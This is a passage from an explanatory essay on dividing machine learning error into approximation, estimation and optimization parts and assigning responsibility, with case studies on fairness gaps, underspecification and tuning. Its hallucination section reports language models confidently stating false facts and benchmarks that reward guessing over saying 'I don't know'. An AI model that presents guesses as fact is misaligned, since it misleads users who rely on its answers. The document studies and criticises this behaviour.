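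Their largest experiment used 32,561 records from the American census to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut this gap by 40%. Fitted curves suggested that with unlimited data it would still be about 4 points, and that the gap in false positives (low earners classified as high earners) would be about 8 points, almost unchanged. More records of the same kind would therefore do little to reduce the gap in false positives.

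Chen and colleagues then looked for people whose inputs might lack relevant information. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that more detailed job categories might help, which would mean collecting more information about each person rather than data on more people.

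A second experiment predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the model is for that group, and an assessor has to measure the errors. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In a third experiment, on book reviews, the mean squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and the results suggested that more reviews from the less represented gender might close the gap.

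This last result comes closest to a finding of fault, because book reviews are easy to collect, but it rests on an extrapolation. The method also depends on the labels being correct, so it would not have revealed the problem with the health score that predicted cost.

Small groups can benefit from data about other groups. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each group, both groups' error rates rose because each classifier had fewer examples. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) extends the same decomposition of error to training that combines labelled and unlabelled examples. That could matter where records are plentiful and labels are expensive, although unlabelled records can't reduce the noise.

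### Facts that appear only once

Some facts have no pattern that would let a learner infer them from other facts. If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, a model can't work it out from other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to partly explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models present as fact. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

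Their analysis begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They turn the model into a judge by counting a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The judge's test consists half of valid responses and half of random errors. They prove that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of possible errors and δ measures miscalibration (here, a mismatch between how often the model and the training text produce responses above the threshold). For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is small. If the judge can do no better than guess on unseen birthdays, its error rate there is near one half, and a calibrated model will almost always be wrong when it states one.

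Kalai and colleagues estimate how much of the population a model has not seen by adapting a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 8 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

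The full theorem subtracts several corrections from that 20%. The largest is usually (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and rises to 18% with a hundred million.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and *Innovation* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind that version. One is that the model has no reliable signal to separate true statements from false ones outside its training text. That is reasonable for birthdays, but less so for birthplaces, because a person's name is a clue to where they were born.

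Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors with other causes:

- The model class may be too poor. A model that looks only at the previous two words can't know whether to complete "completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", so it fails on at least half of a balanced set of such sentences.
- The model may represent its input badly. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it received as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model that spelled the word out first got it right.
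- Some questions, such as decrypting a message without the key, take too much computation.
- A question may differ from anything in training, or the training text may itself be wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, classifies error from a poor model class as approximation error and error on facts that follow no pattern as estimation error. In practice, more data would not remove this estimation error, because no dataset will include everyone's birthday.

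### Why models guess

None of this means a finished product has to make things up. The bound applies to calibrated models, and developers can train a model further after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that hallucinations persist largely because of how the industry grades its models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper worked this way. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but it was wrong more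 than three quarters of the time, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 text misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version has 3.) A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering and zero from abstaining. Answering pays only if p is above 0.75. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.6, and at 60% it is −0.6.

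Two hypothetical models illustrate the effect on a ranking. Each always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |
| Answers only what it knows | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without the safeguard,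 all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 points, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question, even though the question included the penalty.

### Objections and later results

Kate Soule of IBM observes in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that never answers is safe but useless. The scoring rule partly deals with this, because a model that always abstains gets zero and a well-calibrated one does better, but it doesn't settle what the threshold should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

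Training a model to abstain sensibly is also difficult. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards soon drove abstention to zero, while a fixed one-point penalty for errors made models abstain too much, and their accuracy fell. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results with moderate rewards for abstaining, which cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A fixed reward still imposes one attitude to risk on every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to make models follow whatever threshold the user states, and notes that an earlier attempt did not change models' behaviour when the threshold changed. A developer may therefore have taken reasonable care even if its model abstains imperfectly.

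Storchan (2026) raises a more political objection in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*. He reads the 2025 paper as a statement of OpenAI's position as well as a technical contribution, and thinks it invites people to treat language models as work assistants instead of encyclopedias. His objection has some merit, since three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and tracing false answers to statistics and public benchmarks is convenient for a company that sells its models' answers. Although OpenAI doesn't control other people's leaderboards, it controls the rewards in its own training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects one possible excuse, that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that models can abstain.

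### Not knowing and answering anyway

A model that lacks data about a question doesn't have to give a false answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received 200 invented names of microbes and had explicit permission to answer "NA". No model could have had data about these microbes, yet the rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The missing data can't explain that range, so the differences must come from the models and how their developers built and trained them.

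GPT-5-nano was the best model in that test, but it didn't do well under harder conditions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the same model hallucinated 85.1% of the time on HalluHard, a set of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Abstaining is much easier when the question offers "NA" as an option than in the middle of a long answer that is mostly right.

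A shortage of training data is a poor excuse for misreporting a source that the system can look up. HalluHard also reports that web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. On research questions, search cut references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% still had content that the cited source didn't support.

"Too little data" may excuse developers when their system doesn't know Kalai's birthday. It doesn't excuse them for letting the system state a date with confidence, when asking the same question twice would have shown that it was guessing. It also doesn't excuse them for failing to collect data they could easily have collected, or for failing to find out whether they needed more, since ignorance can itself be a failure of care. Where a mistake couldn't be undone, the system should stop and ask for help.

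Abstaining can also do harm. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that two models with 85% accuracy behave very differently if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%, and that leaderboards don't distinguish them. It also notes that existing abstention-aware tests include no audit by subgroup. A diagnostic system could keep its error rates equal across groups by declining to answer for most patients from a group that its training data barely covered. This would spare those patients false diagnoses, but few of them would get any diagnosis, and the developer would still have to explain why it hadn't collected more of their records.

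## Testing whether training failed to find the best available model

In the digit example, the engineer stopped training at "always 0", a classifier that gets four of the ten training examples wrong, although another linear classifier gets only one wrong. This looks like the clearest fault in the example, because the better classifier was available with the same data and model class. An assessor still has to show that the search failed, that the failure made the system worse, and that someone could reasonably have prevented it.

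### Training loss and true risk

Bottou and Bousquet describe an unfinished search as one that returns a model whose training loss is within a tolerance, ρ, of the lowest the class allows. Optimization error is the difference in true risk between the returned model and the model with the lowest training loss. It can be very different from the gap in training loss, as with four of the linear classifiers.

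| Classifier | Training mistakes | Training error above the minimum | True risk | Optimization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs only on 10 (the minimizer) | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Errs only on 11 (best in class) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Errs only on 00 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Always 0 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last two classifiers fall equally short in training, but one has half again as much optimization error as the other.

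The tolerance does limit the damage. Let G be the largest gap between training error and true risk for any predictor in the class. The returned model's true risk is at most G above its training error, which is at most ρ above the minimum. The minimum is no higher than the training error of the best-in-class predictor, which is at most G above that predictor's true risk. In the earlier notation, therefore,

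R(t) ≤ R(c) + ρ + 2G

As the digit example showed at the start, a limit of this kind can be far above the actual risk.

The formula also shows when more precision would barely help. For a class with d adjustable weights and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet bound the average size of G by a constant times √(d/n). With 100 weights, 10,000 examples and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.1. With G at 0.1, cutting ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower ρ + 2G only from 0.21 to about 0.20.

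### Scoring a better model under the system's own objective

The minimum training loss is usually unknown, so an assessor can't directly calculate how far above it a training run ended. In his Stanford lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng teaches a test that needs only one other model that does better than the system's.

His example is a spam filter. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature of a message and turns the weighted total into a probability, gets 2% of spam and 2% of genuine mail wrong. A support vector machine (SVM), which learns the weights by a different method, gets 10% of spam wrong but only 0.01% of genuine mail. If the two kinds of mail are equally common, the SVM is the better filter as soon as losing one genuine message is worse than letting through about four spam messages. The team would still rather use logistic regression because it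 needs less computation. The test has three steps:

1. Write down what the team cares about, here accuracy with extra weight on genuine mail, and confirm that the SVM does better on it.
2. Write down the objective, J, that logistic regression tries to maximize. It rewards weights that make the training labels probable and penalizes large weights.
3. Calculate J for the SVM's weights and for the weights that logistic regression found.

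If the SVM's weights have the higher J, the search failed to maximize J. Ng's remedies are to run more iterations or switch to Newton's method, which usually needs fewer steps. If the SVM's weights don't have a higher J, then J is the wrong objective, and the remedy is to change the penalty or use the SVM.

Doubling the SVM's weights and threshold changes J without changing any classification. The assessor should therefore compute J with both scaled by several different factors before concluding that the SVM does worse on it.

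### A tally over many errors

Ng's handbook applies the same idea to single answers, in what he calls the Optimization Verification test. A speech recognition system gives each possible sentence a score, such as its estimated probability given the audio, and searches for the highest-scoring one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 6 × 10^18 four-word sentences, far too many to score. Beam search therefore builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few most promising beginnings.

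Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots". After "I love", the model gives "robots" a probability of 0.40 and "machine" 0.35, and the search keeps only the top candidate. The sentence ends after "robots" with probability 0.5, so the output scores 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. After "machine", the model gives "learning" a probability of 0.9, and the sentence then ends with probability 0.9, so the correct sentence scores 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.28. The search failed because it missed this higher-scoring sentence, which it would have found by keeping two candidates. But if the model had given "machine" only 0.15, the correct sentence would have scored about 0.12, and the error would come from the model's scores.

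A single error is weak evidence, so Ng runs the test on every error in the development set. In his illustration, 95% of the errors come from the scores and 5% from the search. At that rate, a perfect search would remove only about ten of 200 errors.

This search happens after training, each time someone uses the system. The scores come from training, so the 95% may include approximation, estimation and optimization error from that stage. Going by the tally, whoever built the search is mostly not at fault, but the tally doesn't show who is responsible for the scores.

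### How the test can mislead

The better model has to belong to the model class. The correct digit rule makes no mistakes on the ten examples and the minimizer makes one, but no linear classifier can represent the correct rule. An assessor who used that rule for comparison would blame the engineer even if training had found the minimizer.

In Ng's helicopter example, a learning algorithm trains a controller in a simulator to minimize a cost function, but the controller flies worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in simulation but badly in reality, Ng blames the simulator. Otherwise he compares the controller's cost with the pilot's. If the pilot's cost is lower, he blames the learning algorithm, and if it isn't, he blames the cost function. But a controller too simple to fly like the pilot would also have a higher cost, however well the algorithm trained it, so Ng could wrongly blame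 the algorithm.

The test can also miss a failed search if the comparison model is poor. The classifier that errs only on 00 has a lower true risk than "always 0" but makes the same number of training mistakes. From this comparison, we would attribute the fault to the objective, even though a classifier with one training mistake was available. Ng's slides say that logistic regression "succeeded" at maximizing J in such a case. That is too strong, because the comparison shows only that it did at least as well as the SVM.

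A verdict against the objective does not always mean that someone chose the wrong loss. If the training sample is unrepresentative, the best-in-class predictor can make more training mistakes than the minimizer despite having a lower true risk. Measuring both accuracy and J on the same examples avoids confusing this sampling problem with a poorly chosen loss.

### Longer runs, restarts and a deliberately small sample

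An engineer without a better model can look for one, most simply by training for longer. If the training loss falls clearly, the first run was unfinished. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the run had finished. Ng warns in the lecture that it is often very hard to tell from the objective whether an algorithm has converged.

Another way to test this is to restart training from different random weights. If one run ends with four training mistakes and another with one, the first run did not find the best available model. If every run ends at the same loss, they may all have reached the minimum or all got stuck in the same way.

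The quickest check is to train on a couple of dozen examples and see whether the model gets every one right. A large neural network should manage this, so a failure usually means a programming mistake or a badly chosen setting. The check is only informative if some model in the class can fit the sample. For example, a linear classifier can learn the exclusive-or of two bits on the pairs 00, 01 and 10, but it cannot fit all four pairs however long it trains. Success shows only that the program can solve an easy problem. But the check usually takes minutes, so an engineer who skipped it and released a broken system has little excuse.

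### When the best model is too hard to find

Blaming the engineer assumes that somebody could have found the better classifier in a reasonable time. If some linear classifier fits every training example, linear programming, a standard method, finds one efficiently. With noisy labels, finding the best linear classifier can become intractable.

*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers examples with yes-or-no inputs where a very simple rule, such as "inputs 3 and 7 are both yes", agrees with nearly all the labels. Such a rule is itself a linear classifier. The paper proves that finding a linear classifier that gets even slightly more than half of the examples right is still NP-hard. So even when some linear classifier fits 99% of the examples, no efficient method is guaranteed to find one that fits 51%, unless P = NP, which most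 computer scientists doubt.

*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that the difficulty remains even when a method may return any predictor. No efficient method can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50%, even when the best linear classifier is almost perfect. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

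Well-behaved inputs help only partly. If each input variable follows a standard normal distribution, a known method gets within ε of the best linear classifier's error, but its running time is roughly the number of variables raised to a power proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε quadruples the exponent, and Tiegel shows that this running time is close to the best possible.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to boundaries that pass through the origin, assuming that Learning With Errors, a related cryptographic problem, is hard. It also cites efficient methods that, for the same kind of input, guarantee an error within a constant multiple of the lowest possible. Hardness is therefore a much weaker excuse for a classifier with high error when the best classifier is nearly perfect.

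The computation a search requires also limits the assessor. Huang and Juba study audits that search among groups defined by linear rules for the one a system treats most unequally. Under their assumption, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a group with even a modest fraction of the worst inequality. An auditor who missed such a group was therefore not necessarily careless, although a short list of groups is easy to check one by one.

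These proofs rule out a method that works on every dataset, but a particular dataset may be easy. In the digit example, the engineer could have tried all 14 linear classifiers. If a restart or an SVM produces a better model with ordinary effort, hardness can't explain why the engineer didn't find it. Hardness is the strongest excuse when a serious search has found nothing better.

Minimizing the number of mistakes directly is hard, so most engineers minimize a smoother loss instead. Logistic regression's loss has no false minima, so a computer can get as close to its lowest value as anyone wants, but the resulting model may still make more mistakes than the best available model would. Whether those extra mistakes count as optimization error depends on which loss the assessor specified at the start.

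### When stopping early helps

Suppose the engineer stops the run at the classifier that errs only on 11, before it reaches the minimizer. The training error is then 0.10 above the minimum, but the true risk is 0.18, and finishing the run would have raised it to 0.26. The optimization error is −0.08, which cancels the estimation error of 0.08.

With only ten examples this would be luck. But if the engineer had set aside another 500, the earlier classifier would make about 90 mistakes on them and the later one about 130. Keeping the earlier one would then be good practice.

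Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that the benefit can be unlimited. They study models with so many weights that they can fit every training label. Once a model does that, it can still reduce its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme, so the weights keep growing. Logistic loss charges −ln q when the model gave the true label a probability of q. Suppose a model is right on all its training examples and on 90% of new cases:

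| Confidence in every answer | Training loss | Loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.921 |
| 99.999999% | 0.00000001 | 1.842 |

The error rate on new cases is 10% throughout, but the loss on them grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero. Wu and colleagues show that the excess risk of a suitably stopped run shrinks to zero, while that of an endless run goes to infinity. Stopping early can also reduce the number of mistakes, since in some of these problems any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to do well, and an early-stopped run needs far fewer. An engineer can therefore do harm by removing all of the optimization error, although the proofs assume that the model class contains the truth and don't show that stopping early always helps.

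Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, measure optimization error on the training data, as Berner and colleagues do, so the error can't be negative under their definition. An assessor who reads that a system has a large optimization error should therefore check how the term is defined before concluding that the error did any harm.

### Bad optimizers that learn well

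Ordinary gradient descent calculates how the loss on all n examples would change before it adjusts the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes each adjustment using one random example, so its steps are much cheaper but noisier. Bottou and Bousquet estimate the time each takes to bring the training loss within ρ of the minimum, apart from constant factors:

gradient descent: n d κ log(1/ρ)

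SGD: d ν κ² / ρ

κ measures how much the loss's curvature varies with direction, and ν reflects how much the direction in which to adjust the weights varies between examples. With a million examples and κ and ν both equal to 10, gradient descent needs about 70 times as long as SGD to reach a tolerance of 0.001, but SGD needs about seven times as long as gradient descent to reach 0.000001.

That extra precision is rarely useful. With 1,000 weights and a million examples, estimation error is on the order of 0.001 even under favourable assumptions, so making ρ much smaller than that barely reduces total error. Bottou and Bousquet compared four methods and concluded that, when computing time is the limit, the two stochastic methods are the worst optimizers but give the lowest error on new cases.

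"The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning" compares upper bounds on the error for large problems, assuming a fixed linear class and a convex loss. Neural networks meet neither condition. The bound on SGD's training time also grows with κ², where κ is the condition number, so SGD can be slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The paper's finding that imprecise optimization can be the best use of limited computing time doesn't excuse an engineer who has few examples and plenty of computing time, because that engineer could search more precisely.

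Chen, Jin and Yu find another drawback of fast optimization. They call an algorithm stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's loss on any case. For smooth convex losses, they prove that the sum of worst-case optimization error and instability is at least on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. An algorithm that reaches the minimum faster must therefore be less stable. Instability gives only an upper bound on the gap between training loss and true risk, so a less stable algorithm won't always do worse. But ranking two engineers by training loss can still be wrong, because the model with the lower training loss may have the higher true risk.

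### Settings that nobody tuned

Engineers also choose hyperparameters, settings that training doesn't learn, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A bad choice can increase any part of the excess risk. A tree that is too shallow adds approximation error, and a badly chosen learning rate can add optimization error.

In *Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation*, Ram, Gray and colleagues (2023) give this error its own term, the risk at the chosen setting minus the risk at the best setting on the list. They tuned LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on 40 datasets. They missed the best setting in 50% to 95% of cases, depending on the size of the dataset, the measure of accuracy and how much data they held out. The average relative loss from a miss was about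 1% to 2% on the smallest datasets and 0.2% to 0.3% on the largest. Missing the best setting is therefore normal and usually does little harm, so it would be unreasonable to call it careless without evidence of a larger loss.

After tuning, engineers usually retrain the chosen model on all the data, including the part they had held out, but this can make the model worse. In 400 tuning problems, retraining improved the test error in 65% of cases and worsened it in 22%. Ram and colleagues also found, in experiments with neural networks on artificial data, that a suitably loose training tolerance during tuning halved the computing time without worsening the results.

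The choice of hyperparameters may also depend on which examples the engineer happened to hold out. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) analyses tuning over several splits of the data and divides the resulting excess error into three terms. A team can repeat its own tuning on new splits to see whether the same setting performs best.

Repeated tuning is a fair expectation only if each run takes few resources. A team that has the resources for only one full-size run, and must choose its settings from smaller runs, can't reasonably be expected to find the best settings, but it should at least have tried several learning rates in the small runs.

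## Why the terms are hard to separate in large neural networks

Estimation error and optimization error both use the empirical risk minimizer as a reference point, and nearly all the examples so far have had only one. A large neural network usually has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit every example perfectly. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, point out that two minimizers have the same training error but can have different true risks. The two error terms therefore depend on which minimizer the assessor uses as the reference point.

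Suppose every case in the digit example also comes with a random serial number that never repeats and has nothing to do with the label. The model class now contains every rule that uses the digits, the serial number or both. Two very different rules fit any training sample perfectly, flipped labels included:

- The first rule follows the correct digit rule, except that it reverses its answer for the serial numbers of training examples with flipped labels. Those numbers never come up again, so its true risk is 0.10, the lowest possible.
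- The second rule recites the training labels by serial number and answers 0 to everything else. Its true risk is 0.50.

Suppose training returns the second rule. If the assessor takes the first rule as the minimizer, the estimation error is zero and the optimization error is 0.40, which suggests the engineer is at fault. If the assessor takes the second rule as the minimizer, the estimation error is 0.40 and the optimization error is zero, which suggests the data collector is at fault.

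It would be unfair to blame either the data collector or the engineer. The second rule would still fit perfectly after a million more examples, so the collector couldn't have ruled it out, and the engineer did reach the lowest possible training error. The outcome depended on which of the perfectly fitting rules the training algorithm tends to find. That tendency depends on the starting weights, the step size and the architecture, which several people may have chosen for other reasons.

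With the logistic loss there may be no minimizer at all, because of the endless growth in the weights that Wu and colleagues studied.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

Textbooks used to teach that as a model class grows, error on new cases falls and then rises, because approximation error shrinks while estimation error increases. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues coined the term "double descent" for a pattern in which the error falls again after the rise. The error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit the training data exactly.

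Linear regression shows why in a simple case. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the inputs are independent and standard normal, and the noise in the outcomes has variance 1. With p weights, fitting the noise adds an average of p/(99 − p) to the squared error on new cases if p is below 99. If p is above 101 and training picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights, fitting the noise adds an average of 100/(p − 101).

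| Number of weights | Error from fitting noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

A model with 98 weights has little freedom in how it fits the data, so it needs huge weights to fit the noise. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them. Gradient descent finds that solution if every weight starts at zero.

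The table omits a second effect. With only 100 examples and 1,000 equally informative inputs, the smallest-weight fit misses 90% of the true pattern. The total error is low only in easier problems. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2020 that linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which is called benign overfitting, if a few directions in the inputs carry most of the pattern and many weak ones can absorb the noise. The first rule in the serial-number example is an extreme case, since it memorizes every flipped label without predicting any worse.

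That a network was too big for its data is a weak reason to fault its designer. In Barron's bound, every extra node adds to the estimation term, but the bound is an upper limit, and the actual error can fall as nodes are added.

More data can even make a model worse. With 200 weights, going from 100 examples to 190 raises the error from fitting noise from about 1 to about 21, because this error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. A collector who nearly doubled the sample would have made the model much worse through no fault of their own. A penalty on large weights removes most of the peak, so an engineer who left it out would be more at fault than the collector.

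### Equal on the test set, different in use

Sometimes even the true risk is about the same for several candidate predictors. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training population. Those predictors may behave very differently on other data, and the usual held-out test provides no basis for choosing among them.

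D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, then β = 0.4 with D = 5 fits the data, and so does β = 0.3 with D = 10. The first pair predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 30%. In their simulation, two equally good fits gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the program's starting guess for D determined which forecast it produced. More case counts from the early weeks would hardly help distinguish the fits, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

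D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes random choices in training such as the initial weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

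The same problem appeared in a medical system. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one.

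Some of the copies work well, but nothing in the pipeline favours them over the ones that fail. This differs somewhat from the usual problem of distribution shift, where the training data favour the wrong predictor and every copy fails in much the same way.

### Who chose the failing model?

Suppose a clinic receives one of the ten copies, and it does badly on images from the clinic's new camera. Nobody picked that copy for how it behaves on those images. The developer could truthfully say that a different seed would have given a better model and that nobody could have known which seed.

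This defence explains why the developer couldn't have picked a good seed in advance, but not why nobody tested the finished model on the camera before the clinic did. The developer knew, or could easily have found out, that clinics use different cameras, and gathering a few hundred labelled images is a small burden compared with the harm of missed eye disease.

An unlucky seed often explains less of a model's error than it seems to. If the 50 ImageNet scores are normally distributed, the best copy would classify about 25% of the pixelated photographs correctly, compared with an average of 20%. Even with the luckiest seed, the model would lose about 50 percentage points of accuracy to pixelation, so the pipeline's designers can't attribute that loss to chance.

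How a developer should handle seeds depends on how expensive training is. Developers can usually afford to repeat a short final stage ten times, as D'Amour and colleagues did, but not the whole training of a leading language model. The developer of such a model should instead focus on stress-testing the one it has. A developer who trains several copies and keeps the one with the best stress-test score needs fresh data for the final check, because some of that copy's lead will be due to luck.

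Audits have a similar weakness. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in how their accuracy varied between skin types, although sampling noise could explain the variation for most types. If an auditor approves one copy, the developer can't assume that the approval still holds after retraining with a new seed.

### Bias and variance are a different split

Many engineers avoid the minimizer by estimating bias and variance, as Chen and colleagues did to compare groups. With squared loss, the average prediction of models trained on many random training sets replaces the majority answer. Bias (often called squared bias) is the average squared gap between this averaged model and the Bayes predictor. Variance is the average squared gap between the individual models and the averaged one.

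It's tempting to read bias as the designer's share and variance as the data collector's. Brown and Ali found numerous sources that treat this split as equivalent to approximation and estimation error, and they proved that it isn't. Averaged over training sets,

bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimization error + estimation variance

Estimation bias is the averaged model's risk minus the risk of the best-in-class predictor. Estimation variance is the minimizer's average risk minus the averaged model's risk. Their sum, the average estimation error, can't be negative, but estimation bias can be, because the averaged model may lie outside the model class.

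Their example uses regression stumps, which predict one number below a threshold and another above it.

| x | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.55 |
| 1.6 to 2.1 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Above 2.1 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The average has three levels, so it isn't a stump, and it fits the data better than any stump can.

Suppose that the averaged model is exactly right, that x is spread evenly from 0 to 3, and that the minimizer is each of the two stumps half the time. The bias is then zero, and the variance is 0.32. The best possible stump, which jumps from 6.55 to 8.9 at x = 1.6, still has an excess risk of 0.21. This is the approximation error, and an estimation bias of −0.21 cancels it. Unlimited data would remove only 0.11 of the 0.32. To remove the rest, the designer has to allow a second threshold or combine many stumps into one predictor. An assessor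 who looked only at the bias and variance would mistakenly clear the designer and ask for more data.

Brown and Ali saw the same effect in an experiment with regression trees. Beyond a depth of six, the bias was about zero, although even the best tree of that depth couldn't match the true function. The bias/variance and approximation/estimation decompositions do agree for ordinary linear regression. For the 0-or-1 loss, the error isn't a simple sum of noise, bias and variance, so Chen and colleagues had to weight the terms.

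Variance is no better as a measure of the collector's share, since it includes optimization error. Brown and Ali say that optimization error is close to zero in networks that fit their training data perfectly, and that the peak in double descent must therefore come from estimation variance. That is reasonable if "the minimizer" means whichever perfect fit training found. But that definition would assign the whole 0.40 in the serial-number example to estimation error, including the part caused by the training algorithm's tendency to find some perfect fits rather than others.

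### Splitting the error of 169 image models

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* is a serious attempt to measure a split of this kind on real networks. A self-supervised system first trains an encoder on unlabelled images, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, then learns the labels from those numbers. The study covers 169 encoders from seven years of research and divides their error into four parts:

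| Part | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| Approximation | The architecture can't do the task |
| Representation usability | A linear probe can't use what the encoder learned |
| Probe generalization | The probe had too few labelled examples |
| Encoder generalization | The encoder had too few unlabelled images |

Retraining 169 encoders on new data would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers kept each encoder fixed and varied the images on which they trained and tested the probe.

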